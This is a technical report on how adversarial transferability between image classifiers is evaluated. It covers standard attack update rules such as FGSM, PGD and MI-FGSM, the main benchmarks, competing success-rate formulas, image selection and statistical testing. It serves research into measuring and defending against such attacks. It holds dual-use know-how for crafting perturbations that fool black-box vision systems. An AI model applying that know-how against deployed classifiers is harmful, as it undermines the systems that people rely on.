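# How adversarial transferability is measured: evaluation protocols and benchmarks for image classifiers

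## How a transfer experiment works and which benchmarks exist

An adversarial image is an ordinary picture with a small, deliberate alteration that makes an image classifier give it the wrong label. The alteration usually looks like faint noise, and people often cannot see it. Adversarial transferability is the tendency of such an image to cause errors in classifiers other than the one the attacker used to compute it. Security researchers care about this because attackers can rarely inspect a deployed system, but they can download a public model that does a similar job and prepare their images on it. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) put the share of adversarial images that transfer at anywhere from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the two models, the dataset and other factors. Because this range is so wide, a transfer rate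 is hard to interpret without knowing how the experimenters measured it.

The surrogate model is the one the attacker has full access to and uses to compute the adversarial image. The victim model is the one on which the attacker tries the finished image. Some papers call the surrogate the source or substitute model, and the victim the target model. The transfer rate is the share of counted adversarial images that the victim misclassifies. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the victim, so no transfer is necessary. In a query attack, the attacker sends images to the victim and uses its outputs to improve the attack. A pure transfer attack uses neither full access to the victim nor feedback from it. The attacker finishes the image offline and submits it once.

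### One experiment from start to finish

Suppose the surrogate is ResNet-50 and the victim is VGG-19. Both are convolutional networks, which pass small learned filters across an image. Both were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. The experimenter takes a labelled photograph, resizes it to ResNet-50's input size of 224 by 224 pixels, and runs it through the surrogate.

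A classifier is a function f that takes an image x and returns a label f(x). It computes one score per class, called a logit, converts the logits into probabilities, and returns the class with the highest probability. The loss J(x, y) measures how wrong the classifier is on an image x with true label y. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the true class. This loss is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01.

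Training adjusts a network's weights to lower the loss, whereas an attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image's pixels to raise it. To choose those adjustments, the attacker uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, ∇ₓJ(x, y), which measures how fast the loss would change as each colour value of each pixel increases. Computing this gradient requires the network's weights, which is why the attacker needs a surrogate.

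Without a limit, this procedure could turn the photograph into something else entirely. So the experimenter sets a norm budget, written ε (epsilon), and requires the altered image x′ to stay within it. Two ways of measuring the alteration dominate:

- The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single colour value. A budget of 16/255 means that no value may move by more than 16 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness.
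- The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes, so it depends on how many values move as well as on how far they move.

Two changes to an image can have the same L∞ norm but very different L2 norms. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values. Whether one value or all of them change by 16/255, the L∞ norm is 16/255, but the L2 norm is about 0.06 for one value and about 24.3 for all of them.

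The experimenter then stores the finished image, in memory or as a file, and feeds it to VGG-19. An untargeted attack succeeds if VGG-19 returns any wrong label, f(x′) ≠ y. A targeted attack succeeds only if it returns one particular wrong label t that the attacker chose beforehand, f(x′) = t. Repeating this over N images gives the untargeted transfer rate, which Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, write as

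Suc = (1/N) · Σ 1[f(x′ₙ) ≠ yₙ]

where the bracket counts 1 if the victim is wrong on the nth image and 0 if it is right. If VGG-19 misclassifies 430 of 1,000 images, the rate is 43%, though studies differ in which images they admit to the 1,000. Some papers report the complement, victim accuracy, which here is 57%. A lower victim accuracy means a stronger attack.

The condition in the bracket also varies. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) defines transferability by whether the victim's answer changes, f(x) ≠ f(x′), regardless of the true label. For an untargeted attack scored against the true label, the two conditions agree whenever the victim classified the original image correctly. They can differ when it did not. If the victim gives the same wrong answer after the attack, the attack is a success under the formula of Zhao and colleagues but not under the one in *BlackboxBench*.

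The attacker in these experiments also knows more than the phrase "black-box attack" may suggest. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the attacker knows nothing about the victim's architecture, parameters or image pre-processing, but does know its training data, or at least has a surrogate trained on the same dataset. Nearly all the published rates were measured under this shared-data assumption, which doesn't hold for a company's private model with its own data and its own list of labels.

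### The basic update rules

Almost every later attack builds on three short formulas. The oldest is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). It takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

The sign function turns each nonzero entry of the gradient into +1 or −1, so the corresponding colour value moves by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss. If the loss were a linear function of the image, this would be the best possible move within an L∞ budget. The method was based on the idea that neural networks are close enough to linear for this to work.

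Over a distance as large as ε the loss does bend, however. Iterative FGSM, or I-FGSM, therefore takes T smaller steps of size α and computes a fresh gradient at each:

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y))), starting from x₀ = x

Clip moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. When α = ε/T, clipping has no effect, because T steps of that size cannot add up to more than ε. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the same procedure started from a random point inside the budget. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) points out that clipping is necessary in PGD, since the image starts away from x and the attacker may pick any step size.

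Papers use the name PGD inconsistently. Kurakin and colleagues call the name confusing because it already refers to a much more general optimization method, and because the attack differs from I-FGSM only in its starting point. Zhao and colleagues label their baseline PGD, but their formula starts at the unaltered image, which makes it what other papers call I-FGSM. Readers comparing PGD baselines across papers can check the starting point in the first line of each algorithm.

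The third rule adds momentum. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, argued that the two older methods fail to transfer for opposite reasons. FGSM trusts a linear picture of the loss and "underfits" the surrogate. I-FGSM greedily follows the gradient wherever it leads and ends up on some local peak of the loss that is peculiar to the surrogate, so it "overfits". Their remedy, MI-FGSM, keeps a running sum g of past gradients and steps in the direction of that sum:

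gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓJ(xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

The decay factor μ sets how much earlier gradients count. At μ = 0 the rule reduces to I-FGSM, and at μ = 1 every earlier gradient keeps its full weight. The rule divides each new gradient by its L1 norm (the sum of the absolute values) because gradients from different steps vary a good deal in magnitude, and without the division one large gradient could outweigh the rest.

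Suppose, for simplicity, that one colour value has the same normalized gradients under both rules: +3, −1 and −1, in some small unit, over three steps. I-FGSM moves the value up once and down twice, so it ends one step below where it began. With μ = 1, MI-FGSM uses the running sums 3, 2 and 1, which are all positive, so it moves the value up all three times.

For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss with the chosen label t instead of y and subtracts the step to lower that loss. For an L2 budget, the attacker replaces the sign with the gradient or running sum divided by its L2 norm.

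### The families of later attacks

Researchers have since proposed well over a hundred transfer attacks. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, sort them into six families according to the part of the procedure that each one alters:

- Gradient stabilization changes how the attack combines gradients across steps. MI-FGSM belongs here, as does its Nesterov variant NI-FGSM, which computes the gradient a little further along the direction in which the image is already moving.
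- Input transformation alters the image at random before each gradient computation, for instance by resizing and padding it (the attack known as DI), shifting it (TI) or mixing in a picture from another class (Admix), so that the perturbation does not depend on exact pixel positions or values.
- Feature-level losses replace the cross-entropy loss with a distance between the original and the altered image in one of the network's intermediate layers, on the theory that different models share such features more than they share final outputs.
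- Surrogate modification changes the surrogate itself: the attacker retrains it on adversarial images, say, or replaces some of its non-linear functions with smoother ones.
- Generators are separate networks that the attacker trains on extra data to produce perturbations. Once trained, a generator needs a single forward pass per image, followed by clipping to the budget.
- Ensembles compute one adversarial image on several surrogates at once.

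To attack an ensemble of K models, Dong and colleagues take a weighted sum of the models' logits, l(x) = Σ wₖ · lₖ(x), and compute a single loss from it. An attacker can instead average the models' probabilities or their losses.

The boundaries between attack families are partly subjective. For example, Zhao and colleagues, who use five families, classify variance tuning, an attack that averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, as an input transformation. Wang and colleagues classify it as gradient stabilization, and Li and colleagues, who use four families, as a change to the gradient computation. These choices affect results because evaluators mostly compare an attack with others in the same family.

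### The customary protocol and where it came from

A typical paper uses 1,000 "ImageNet-compatible" images, an L∞ budget of 16/255, ten steps of 1.6/255 each, and a convolutional surrogate from the ResNet or Inception family. Wang and colleagues adopt these numbers as "common practice" without further justification. Most of the numbers come from one event.

In 2017, Google Brain organized a competition at NIPS, the machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS. Teams submitted either attacks, which were programs that produced untargeted or targeted adversarial images, or defenses, which were classifiers meant to withstand them. The organizers ran every attack against every defense. They scored each attack by how often it fooled the defenses, and each defense by how many adversarial images it classified correctly. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided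 Denoiser* (2017), which describes the winning defense, reports 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defense teams.

The organizers wanted a problem for which good classifiers already existed, but with images that no team could have tuned its methods to. According to Kurakin and colleagues, they collected images that had never appeared in a public dataset, labeled them with a pretrained ImageNet classifier, and checked the labels by hand. They released 1,000 images for development and kept another 5,000 secret for the final scoring. Judging by their number and origin, the 1,000 images in circulation today are the development set. Each is 299 by 299 pixels, the input size of Inception-v3, and comes with a true label and a target label for targeted attacks.

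The labels began as a classifier's output, so the set probably leans towards pictures that are easy for ImageNet classifiers. Attack designers have also developed and tested their methods on the same 1,000 pictures for most of a decade, so the reason for collecting fresh images largely no longer applies.

The other numbers also match the competition, which allowed L∞ perturbations of between 4 and 16 on the 0-to-255 scale. Dong and colleagues, who won both attack tracks with MI-FGSM, ran ten steps with a decay factor of 1.0. Their experiments used three Inception-type networks and ResNet-152 as surrogates. Researchers now typically use the maximum perturbation of 16/255 and the same ten steps, which gives a step size of 1.6/255. No document traces each number from the competition to current practice, so the connection is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

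This history does not show that the settings suit the questions people now use them to answer. *RobustBlack* (2024) calls the practice outdated because researchers still design and test black-box attacks with large budgets, small architectures and undefended victim models, while white-box research has moved on to standardized tests.

### Evaluations under common settings

Papers that follow the same conventions are still not always comparable, because authors choose their own baselines, victim models and attack settings. Since 2023 several groups have therefore rerun published attacks under shared conditions, and some of the published gains disappeared. Much of the evidence on how to measure transferability comes from five of these evaluations. Four were mentioned above: the study by Zhao and colleagues, TA-Bench by Li and colleagues, BlackboxBench by Zheng and colleagues, and the TransferAttack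 framework by Wang and colleagues.

The fifth benchmark, *TransferBench* (Brau, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), differs somewhat from the others because it covers attacks that compute an image on several surrogates and may then query the victim to refine it. The eight published attacks it compares originally used between 3 and 20 surrogates. The benchmark includes scenarios where the surrogates resemble the victim in architecture, where they come from other families, and where the victim has been hardened against attack.

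In the table, CIFAR-10 is a dataset of small images in ten classes. A vision transformer is a network that cuts an image into patches and relates them to one another without sliding filters.

| Evaluation | Date | Images | Models | Budget and steps | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 2023, revised September 2025 | 5,000 from the ImageNet validation set | 4 convolutional networks, 1 vision transformer, 11 defenses | L∞ 16/255; 10 steps for gradient stabilization, 50 for other iterative attacks | 23 |
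| TA-Bench, Li and colleagues | November 2023 | 5,000 from the ImageNet validation set | 10, each as surrogate and as victim | L∞ 8/255 and L2 5; 100 steps | More than 30 |
| BlackboxBench, Zheng and colleagues | December 2023, later revised | 1,000 competition images; 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images | 5 surrogates and 17 victims on ImageNet; 4 and 9 on CIFAR-10 | L∞ and L2, each targeted and untargeted | 30 transfer attacks, plus 29 query attacks |
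| TransferBench, Brau and colleagues | 2025 | ImageNet and CIFAR-10 | 11 victims, some of them hardened | Same query budget in all scenarios | 15 |
| TransferAttack, Wang and colleagues | February 2026 | 1,000 competition images, resized to 224 by 224 | ResNet-50 as the usual surrogate; 4 convolutional networks, 4 vision transformers, 5 defenses | L∞ 16/255; 10 steps untargeted, 300 targeted | More than 100 |

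Sources differ on some of these counts. An earlier abstract of the TA-Bench paper gives 25 models, but the conference abstract by Li and colleagues gives 10, and the description of the experiments lists 10 by name. The abstract of *TransferBench* gives 17 settings and the project page 16.

The benchmarks also differ in how their attacks search, which the budget column does not show. In TransferAttack, a colour value reaches the 16/255 limit only if all ten steps move it in the same direction. TA-Bench uses steps of 1/255 and a limit of 8/255, so a value can reach the limit in eight steps, and the attack then has 92 more in which to revise it. An attack that needs many steps to converge therefore has a better chance of doing so in TA-Bench.

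Evaluators also disagree about which optimization back-end, the basic iterative procedure to which an attack idea is added, to use when testing new ideas. Zhao and colleagues run each attack's core technique without extras. Wang and colleagues insert most ideas from outside the gradient family into MI-FGSM. For judging new losses and new surrogates, Li and colleagues recommend a much heavier back-end that combines four input transformations with a later momentum variant, because an idea that looks good on plain I-FGSM may add nothing beyond what these simple additions already provide. The heavy back-end better indicates whether a serious attacker would use a technique, but it makes the technique's own effect harder to see.

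The benchmarks also report different metrics. TransferAttack and the study by Zhao and colleagues give a transfer rate for each victim. BlackboxBench averages that rate over all victims, and TransferBench adds the average number of queries per success. TA-Bench reports victim accuracy, averaged over the victims for each surrogate and then over all ten surrogates, along with the results for the best and worst surrogates. A score of 42 therefore means that a victim misclassified 42% of the adversarial images in TransferAttack, but that the victims classified 42% correctly on average in TA-Bench.

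## Which images are counted and what the rate is divided by

Victim models misclassify some images even without an attack, and papers differ in whether they count these images in the transfer rate. They also differ in whether they count images on which the attack failed against its own surrogate. These choices can change the reported rate for the same attack by more than 20 percentage points.

### Five ways to score one experiment

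In a hypothetical test set of 1,000 labelled images, the victim classifies 800 correctly before the attack, so its clean error, the share of unperturbed images it gets wrong, is 20%. After the attack, it misclassifies 250 of those 800 and correctly classifies 10 of the 200 it previously got wrong. The surrogate and the victim both classified 700 images correctly before the attack, and the victim misclassifies 200 of these afterwards. The attack fools the surrogate on 650 of the 700, and it also fools the victim on 195 of those 650.

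In the table, s(·) is the label the surrogate returns, v(·) is the label the victim returns, and #{...} is the number of images that meet every condition in the braces.

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All-image error | #{v(x′) ≠ y} / N | 440 / 1,000 = 44% |
| Victim-correct rate | #{v(x) = y, v(x′) ≠ y} / #{v(x) = y} | 250 / 800 = 31.3% |
| Jointly correct rate | #{s(x) = y, v(x) = y, v(x′) ≠ y} / #{s(x) = y, v(x) = y} | 200 / 700 = 28.6% |
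| Surrogate-fooled rate | #{s(x) = y, v(x) = y, s(x′) ≠ y, v(x′) ≠ y} / #{s(x) = y, v(x) = y, s(x′) ≠ y} | 195 / 650 = 30% |
| Victim accuracy | #{v(x′) = y} / N | 560 / 1,000 = 56% |

**All-image error** is useful to a classifier's operator because it measures how often the classifier will be wrong if every incoming image has been attacked. It overstates the attack's effect, since 190 of the 440 errors were there before the attack. This matters little when a paper compares several attacks on one victim with one set of images, because every score includes the same clean errors. It matters more when a paper compares victims, because a less accurate victim looks more vulnerable. Victim accuracy is 100% minus all-image error, so it is too low by the same amount.

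**The victim-correct rate** is the share of the victim's correct answers that the attack turns into errors. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) uses it, counting only the manipulated images that the victim detected before the attack. This separates failures caused by the attack from errors the detector was already making. However, each victim is tested on a different set of images, which can make a weaker model look more robust than it is. A victim that is right on 500 images is tested only on the 500 that are easiest for it, while one that is right on 900 is tested on harder images as well.

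**The jointly correct rate** counts only images that both the surrogate and the victim classify correctly before the attack. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (2021) defines transferability between two classifiers this way. Its definition for more than two is stricter, since an image transfers only if every other classifier was right before the attack and is wrong after it. Source-correct filtering checks only the surrogate, so the count still includes images that the victim misclassified before the attack, and the set of images differs between surrogates.

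In the example, the victim-correct rate is higher than the jointly correct rate because it includes the 100 images that the victim classified correctly and the surrogate did not, and half of those flip. The numbers are invented, but a difference in this direction is plausible, since an image that one model misclassifies is often close to another model's decision boundary.

**The surrogate-fooled rate** measures how often adversarial images that fool the surrogate also fool the victim. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, call this kind of ratio the "fooling rate" and describe it as the most popular metric in the field. They write it as Q/P, where P is the number of adversarial images that fool the surrogate and Q is the number of those that also fool the victim. This formula does not require the victim to have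 classified the clean images correctly, so Q can include images that the victim already misclassified before the attack. The survey's glossary also defines the fooling rate as the percentage of images that the victim misclassifies, which is the all-image error.

Raw counts of transferred images depend on how accurate the two models are, which is the argument for counting only images that fooled the surrogate. *TREND* (2020) points out that a more accurate surrogate leaves more correctly classified images to attack, and a more accurate victim has more correct predictions that can be flipped. A count of flips therefore rises with the victim's accuracy, whereas the error over all images tends to fall. *TREND* divides the number of images that transferred by the number that fooled the surrogate. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) similarly prefers a conditional probability to a joint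 one, because the joint probability also depends on the accuracy of both models and on how well the attack worked against the surrogate.

*TRS* (2021) uses a joint definition, in which an image counts as transferred in an untargeted attack if both models classify it correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. In the example, 195 images qualify. Dividing by all 1,000 images gives a sixth figure, 19.5%.

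The surrogate-fooled rate can be high even when an attack mostly fails. An attack that fools the surrogate on 10 images out of 700, and the victim on 8 of those 10, scores 80%. The rate also excludes images that fool only the victim. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the input-transformation attack DeCoWA, computed on ResNet-50, causes errors on 92.6% of the images at ResNet-50 and 98.7% at VGG-16. On at least 61 of the 1,000 images, therefore, VGG-16 was wrong and ResNet-50 was right. VGG-16 may have misclassified some of these images before the attack, but an attacker who submits images to VGG-16 has no reason to exclude the rest. The surrogate-fooled rate and the jointly correct rate are almost equal when an attack fools the surrogate on nearly every image, as most iterative attacks do.

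### Dividing by the victim's white-box rate

In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) restrict most of their tests to 500 images that every system under comparison classifies correctly. When victims differ in robustness, they also divide the transfer rate by the victim's white-box rate, which is the success rate of the same attack when it is computed on the victim itself. They reason that a robust victim has a low transfer rate partly because it is hard to fool with any attack.

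In their results, dividing the transfer rate by the white-box rate narrows the gap between two victim models. With PGD, a budget of 4/255 and a surrogate trained to resist attacks, the transfer rate is 7.0% on a hardened ResNet-50 and 2.2% on a hardened ConvNeXt-B, a newer convolutional network. The white-box rates are 32.2% and 14.2%, so the divided rates are 22% and 15%. The ResNet-50's rate is about three times the ConvNeXt-B's before division and about 1.4 times after.

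But the ratio also rises when an attack is weak in the white-box setting. OPS, started from the same surrogate, fools the hardened ResNet-50 on 8.2% of images. Its white-box rate on that model is only 13.4%, so its normalized score is 61%, nearly three times that of PGD. Yet OPS fools only six more images than PGD, 41 against 35. The normalized rate is useful for comparing victims under one attack, but misleading for comparing attacks unless the raw rates are reported with it. Gu and colleagues describe a similar ratio, computed from losses, that divides how far the transferred perturbation shifts the victim's output by how far a white-box perturbation shifts it.

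### The same attacks under two formulas

Few papers report two of these measures for the same adversarial images, but *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning* (Li, Gao and Wang, 2023) does. Its attacks use a surrogate trained in the ordinary, centralized way against a victim trained by federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model on their own data and a server averages their updates. The paper reports victim accuracy over all images, and the surrogate-fooled rate restricted to images that both models originally classified correctly.

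With ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, victim accuracy after the attack is 24.28%, so the all-image error is 75.7%, about 4 points above the surrogate-fooled rate of 71.9%. On ImageNet200, a smaller dataset related to ImageNet, the all-image error is 77.3%, about 23 points above the surrogate-fooled rate of 54.0%.

Most of that difference comes from clean error. Li, Gao and Wang stopped training once the models reached about 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and about 55% on ImageNet200, so the ImageNet200 victim was wrong on some 45% of images before anyone attacked it. The choice of measure even reverses the order of the two results. By all-image error the attack did slightly better on ImageNet200, and by surrogate-fooled rate it did much worse. (The budgets differ, 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 2/255 for ImageNet200, so neither order says much about the datasets themselves.)

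### The clean-error floor

When error is measured over all images, even an attack that does nothing scores the victim's clean error rate. Readers can check this baseline in the study by Zhao and colleagues, which reports clean accuracies alongside success rates. The study uses 5,000 images that four convolutional networks all classify correctly, so those four have a clean error of zero. The vision transformer and the defended models were not used to select the images, so their clean error may be higher.

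The table compares their clean accuracies with the success rates of PGD and RFA, both computed on ResNet-50-type surrogates. RFA uses an adversarially trained surrogate, meaning one trained on adversarial images so that it resists them. The victims AT and FD are also adversarially trained, and DiffPure cleans each image with a diffusion model before classifying it. The comparison was made for this report, and the clean errors and the differences in brackets were calculated from their figures by subtraction.

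| Victim | Clean accuracy | Clean error | Error after PGD | Error after RFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 94.7% | 5.3% | 21.2% (+15.9) | 73.3% (+68.0) |
| DiffPure | 91.7% | 8.3% | 13.1% (+4.8) | 69.4% (+61.1) |
| FD | 81.4% | 18.6% | 18.6% (0.0) | 53.4% (+34.8) |
| AT | 77.8% | 22.2% | 22.1% (−0.1) | 62.0% (+39.8) |

PGD's 22.1% "success" against AT and 18.6% against FD are those models' ordinary error rates. Subtracting each model's ordinary error rate shows that PGD is more effective against DiffPure than against AT, although its raw success rate is higher against AT. Apart from RFA in this version, every attack in the study scores between 21.7% and 26.0% on AT. Zhao and colleagues conclude that AT and FD withstand nearly everything except RFA, and the subtraction strengthens that conclusion.

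A difference of zero does not prove that the attack changed nothing. The rise in all-image error equals the flips from right to wrong minus the recoveries from wrong to right, so the two can cancel. What a reader can recover from published figures is a lower bound on the victim-correct rate:

(all-image error − clean error) / clean accuracy

For the worked example, this gives (44 − 20) / 80 = 30%, slightly below the true 31.3%, because 10 images that were misclassified when clean were classified correctly after the attack. For RFA against AT, it gives 39.8 / 77.8, so the true rate is at least 51%.

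Some scores are even lower than the clean error. GAP, a generator attack, scores 21.7% on AT and 18.2% on FD, each about half a percentage point below the clean error. Against NRP, a network that tries to remove perturbations before classification, GAP scores 2.0%, while the clean error is 9.8%. If both figures cover the same 5,000 images, at least 390 images were misclassified when clean but classified correctly under attack. NRP was trained on similar perturbations, so it may restore attacked images better than it handles clean ones. A difference in test conditions could also explain the gap.

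The benchmark by Wang and colleagues also shows signs of a floor. Of its 27 gradient-based attacks, 21 score between 39.7% and 43.6% on an adversarially trained victim, but the same 21 range from 36.5% to 87.8% on VGG-16. A clean error a little under 40% on the adversarially trained model would explain the narrow range. The targeted results fit this explanation. Targeted rates have almost no floor, because a clean error counts only if the model predicts the one label the attacker chose. Eight of the nine input-transformation attacks score 0.2% or less on that victim, including one that reaches 80.5% on VGG-16. But targeted attacks are also much harder, so settling the question would require the victim's clean accuracy on the 1,000 images.

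The formula printed in a paper often doesn't show whether the rate has a floor. Zhao and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Wang, Zheng and colleagues all print the formula for all-image error, but the rate it gives depends on how the images were chosen, which is usually described some way from the equation. Wang, Zheng and colleagues use images that every system gets right, so the formula gives the jointly correct rate. Wang and colleagues name no filter for their competition images, so it gives the plain all-image error. In the study by Zhao and colleagues it gives a mixture, with a floor for some victims and none for others. For a commercial service whose labels do not match ImageNet's, Zhao and colleagues count any change in the top label, which sets the clean error to zero by definition.

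### What joint filtering costs

Counting only images that every model in the filter classifies correctly removes the floor for those models, but the rate then describes only those images. Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021) required correct predictions from seven models in *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*: AlexNet, SqueezeNet, VGG-16, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and two vision transformers. Of the 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set, 19,025 (38%) met this requirement. A filter can keep no more images than its weakest model classifies correctly, and AlexNet and SqueezeNet are old and comparatively weak.

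Images that pass a joint filter are easy to classify, and such images tend to be hard to attack. Ozbulak and colleagues measured this with a ratio, Q, which is the probability a model gives its second choice divided by the probability it gives its first. A Q near 1 means that the model nearly chose another label. Across their images, Q had a correlation of 0.58 with the number of model pairs between which a PGD image transferred, and 0.42 for MI-FGSM. The filter removes many high-Q images, so it probably lowers the transfer rate below what an attacker would get on unselected photographs that the victim model classifies correctly, whether or not other models do.

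The other drawback is that the set depends on the list of models. Adding a victim removes the images it misclassifies, so every earlier rate has to be recalculated on the smaller set. Li and colleagues report victim accuracy in TA-Bench so that others can add victims later without this recalculation. They selected 5,000 images that all ten of their models classify correctly, so for now a victim accuracy of 42% under attack means an attack success rate of 58% on jointly correct images.

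Reporting accuracy solves only the bookkeeping problem. If someone adds an eleventh model that classifies 90% of the 5,000 images correctly, it will look more vulnerable than it is, because its accuracy starts at 90% while the original ten started at 100%. The vision transformer in the study by Zhao and colleagues has this problem, since its accuracy starts at 94.7%. Adding one table row with each victim's clean accuracy on the exact images used lets readers correct for the difference.

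### Fragile images

Even among images that every model classifies correctly, some are far easier to attack than others. Ozbulak and colleagues attacked all 19,025 such images with PGD, MI-FGSM and CW, which searches for a small L2 perturbation. Each attack had 42 chances to transfer per image, one for every ordered pair of different models, or 799,050 chances in total. PGD succeeded 173,542 times (about 22%), CW 115,688 times (about 14%) and MI-FGSM 535,775 times (about 67%).

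These rates overstate what pure transfer attacks would achieve. The allowed L∞ perturbation was 38/255 for PGD and MI-FGSM, more than twice the usual 16/255. When an attack failed on its surrogate, the experimenters tried up to five target classes per image. They also checked the other six models at every iteration and kept the smallest perturbation that fooled each one. An attacker without access to the victim model could not pick the right iteration. These choices affect the comparison between images less, because every image was treated the same way.

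They then perturbed the images without an attack, using uniform noise, Gaussian noise, or one constant added to every pixel, all within the same limit of 38/255. This changed the predicted label of 9,615 images, about half of the set, for at least one model. The paper calls these images fragile. The category is broad, since each image had several random trials against seven models and one changed label was enough. But the paper reports "completely different" transfer results for the fragile images and the remaining 9,410 under the same attacks and models.

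Their experiment with subsets chosen by Q puts numbers on this. They computed PGD images on the larger vision transformer, ViT-L, and tested them on AlexNet:

- Across the whole set, 34.2% transferred on average.
- Among the tenth of images with the lowest Q, where models were surest of their answer, 1.7% transferred.
- Among the tenth with the highest Q, 88.2% transferred.

AlexNet is the extreme case. For transfer between the two vision transformers, ViT-B and ViT-L, the same two groups averaged 27.5% and 72.8%. Even though every image in the study had passed a joint filter, a paper could report almost any rate for the same attack by choosing its images. This could happen unintentionally, through a rule such as "images classified with high confidence". *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?* (2023) treats difficulty differently, by plotting success against the amount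 of distortion.

### Sampling error

A transfer rate is a proportion measured on a sample of images, so it has a sampling error even if the experimenter chose them at random. For a rate p on n counted images, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors to either side. The error is largest at p = 50%:

| Images counted | 95% interval at a rate of 50% |
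|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 points |
| 500 | ±4.4 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points |
| 5,000 | ±1.4 points |

Here n is the denominator of the chosen formula. In the worked example, the jointly correct rate of 28.6% is computed over 700 images, so its interval is ±3.3 points.

Ozbulak and colleagues tested this by drawing 1,000 images at random from their 19,025, computing the transfer rates, and repeating the procedure 10,000 times. Their main finding is that the rate differed by up to 12.5 percentage points between the lowest and highest draws. That figure matches PGD from ViT-B to ViT-L, where the lowest draw gave 38.7%, the average was 44.7%, and the highest draw gave 51.2%. Their supplement contains slightly larger gaps, up to 13.6 points for PGD from AlexNet to SqueezeNet.

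The result is the distance between the two most extreme rates in 10,000 random draws. Two papers that each drew 1,000 images would usually differ by less, landing within about 4 points of each other. The standard error at 44.7% is 1.6 points, and the extremes of 10,000 random draws typically lie just under four standard errors from the average. That would put them near 39% and 51%, which is almost exactly what the experiment found. Random selection therefore changes the measured rate roughly as much as the textbook formula predicts, while selection by difficulty changes it far more.

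The paper also reports that removing the images with the highest and lowest Q cut the gap from 12.5 to 7.6 points, and it recommends this filtering to make experiments more stable. A drop this large is hard to reconcile with random sampling. When each image is either a success or a failure, the spread between draws depends only on the overall rate, the number of images per draw and the size of the pool. After filtering, the rate from ViT-B to ViT-L was 42.0% and the pool still held 9,511 images, so 10,000 draws should still have spanned about 11 points. Filtering can, however, make two studies' images more alike in difficulty.

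### Comparing two attacks on the same images

The intervals above are too wide when two attacks are run on the same images against the same victim, which is the most common comparison. Suppose attack A fools the victim on 430 of 1,000 images and attack B on 400. If the two results are treated as independent samples, the 3-point difference has a 95% interval of about ±4.3 points, so it could easily be chance.

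When two attacks, A and B, are tested on the same images, their results are not independent, because both tend to succeed on images that are easy to attack and fail on those that are hard. Images on which both succeed or both fail don't help show which attack is stronger, so a paired test uses only the images on which the results differ. The usual paired test, McNemar's test, computes (b − c)² / (b + c), where b is the number of images that only A succeeds on and c is the number that only B succeeds on. If the two attacks were equally strong, a value above 3.84 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time.

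| Both succeed | Only A | Only B | Test value | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 390 | 40 | 10 | 900 / 50 = 18 | A is very probably stronger |
| 250 | 180 | 150 | 900 / 330 = 2.7 | Could be chance |

Both rows have the same two transfer rates, 43% and 40%. A reader who sees only the rates cannot tell which row applies, so the authors have to run the test or publish the outcome for each image. If they also published the clean predictions, anyone could calculate all of the measures in this section.

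Random choices inside the attack also make results vary. Zhao and colleagues note that none of the papers that introduced the 23 attacks they test includes statistical analysis. They ran each attack five times on 1,000 images, one per ImageNet class. Sixteen attacks gave identical results because they involve no randomness. The other seven, which include all five input transformations, had standard deviations between 0.1 and 1.3 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues call these deviations very small, and they are very small compared with most of the gaps in their tables. But with a standard deviation of 1.3 points, two runs of the same attack could differ by more than 3 points, so a paper that claims a gain of that size for a randomized attack needs more than one run.

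## Resizing, cropping, rounding and file formats

The image that an attack computes goes through several conversions before it reaches the victim, although the condition f(x′) ≠ y assumes that the victim receives it unchanged. The attack outputs an array of floating-point numbers, such as 131.6 for one colour value. To make a picture file, the experimenter clips out-of-range values, rounds the rest to whole numbers and saves the result as a PNG or JPEG. The victim's software then loads the file, resizes it, usually crops it, and normalizes the values by rescaling them to the range used in training. Each conversion can weaken the perturbation, and a mistake in any of them can make an attack look stronger or weaker than it is. According to Wang and colleagues, several studies skip the file and test the floating-point array directly.

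### Turning the array into whole numbers

Image files usually store each colour value in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255. In *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Petrov and Hospedales (2019) undo the surrogate's normalization, clip to the range 0 to 255, clip to the norm budget, and round to the nearest whole number, in that order, before testing the image on other models.

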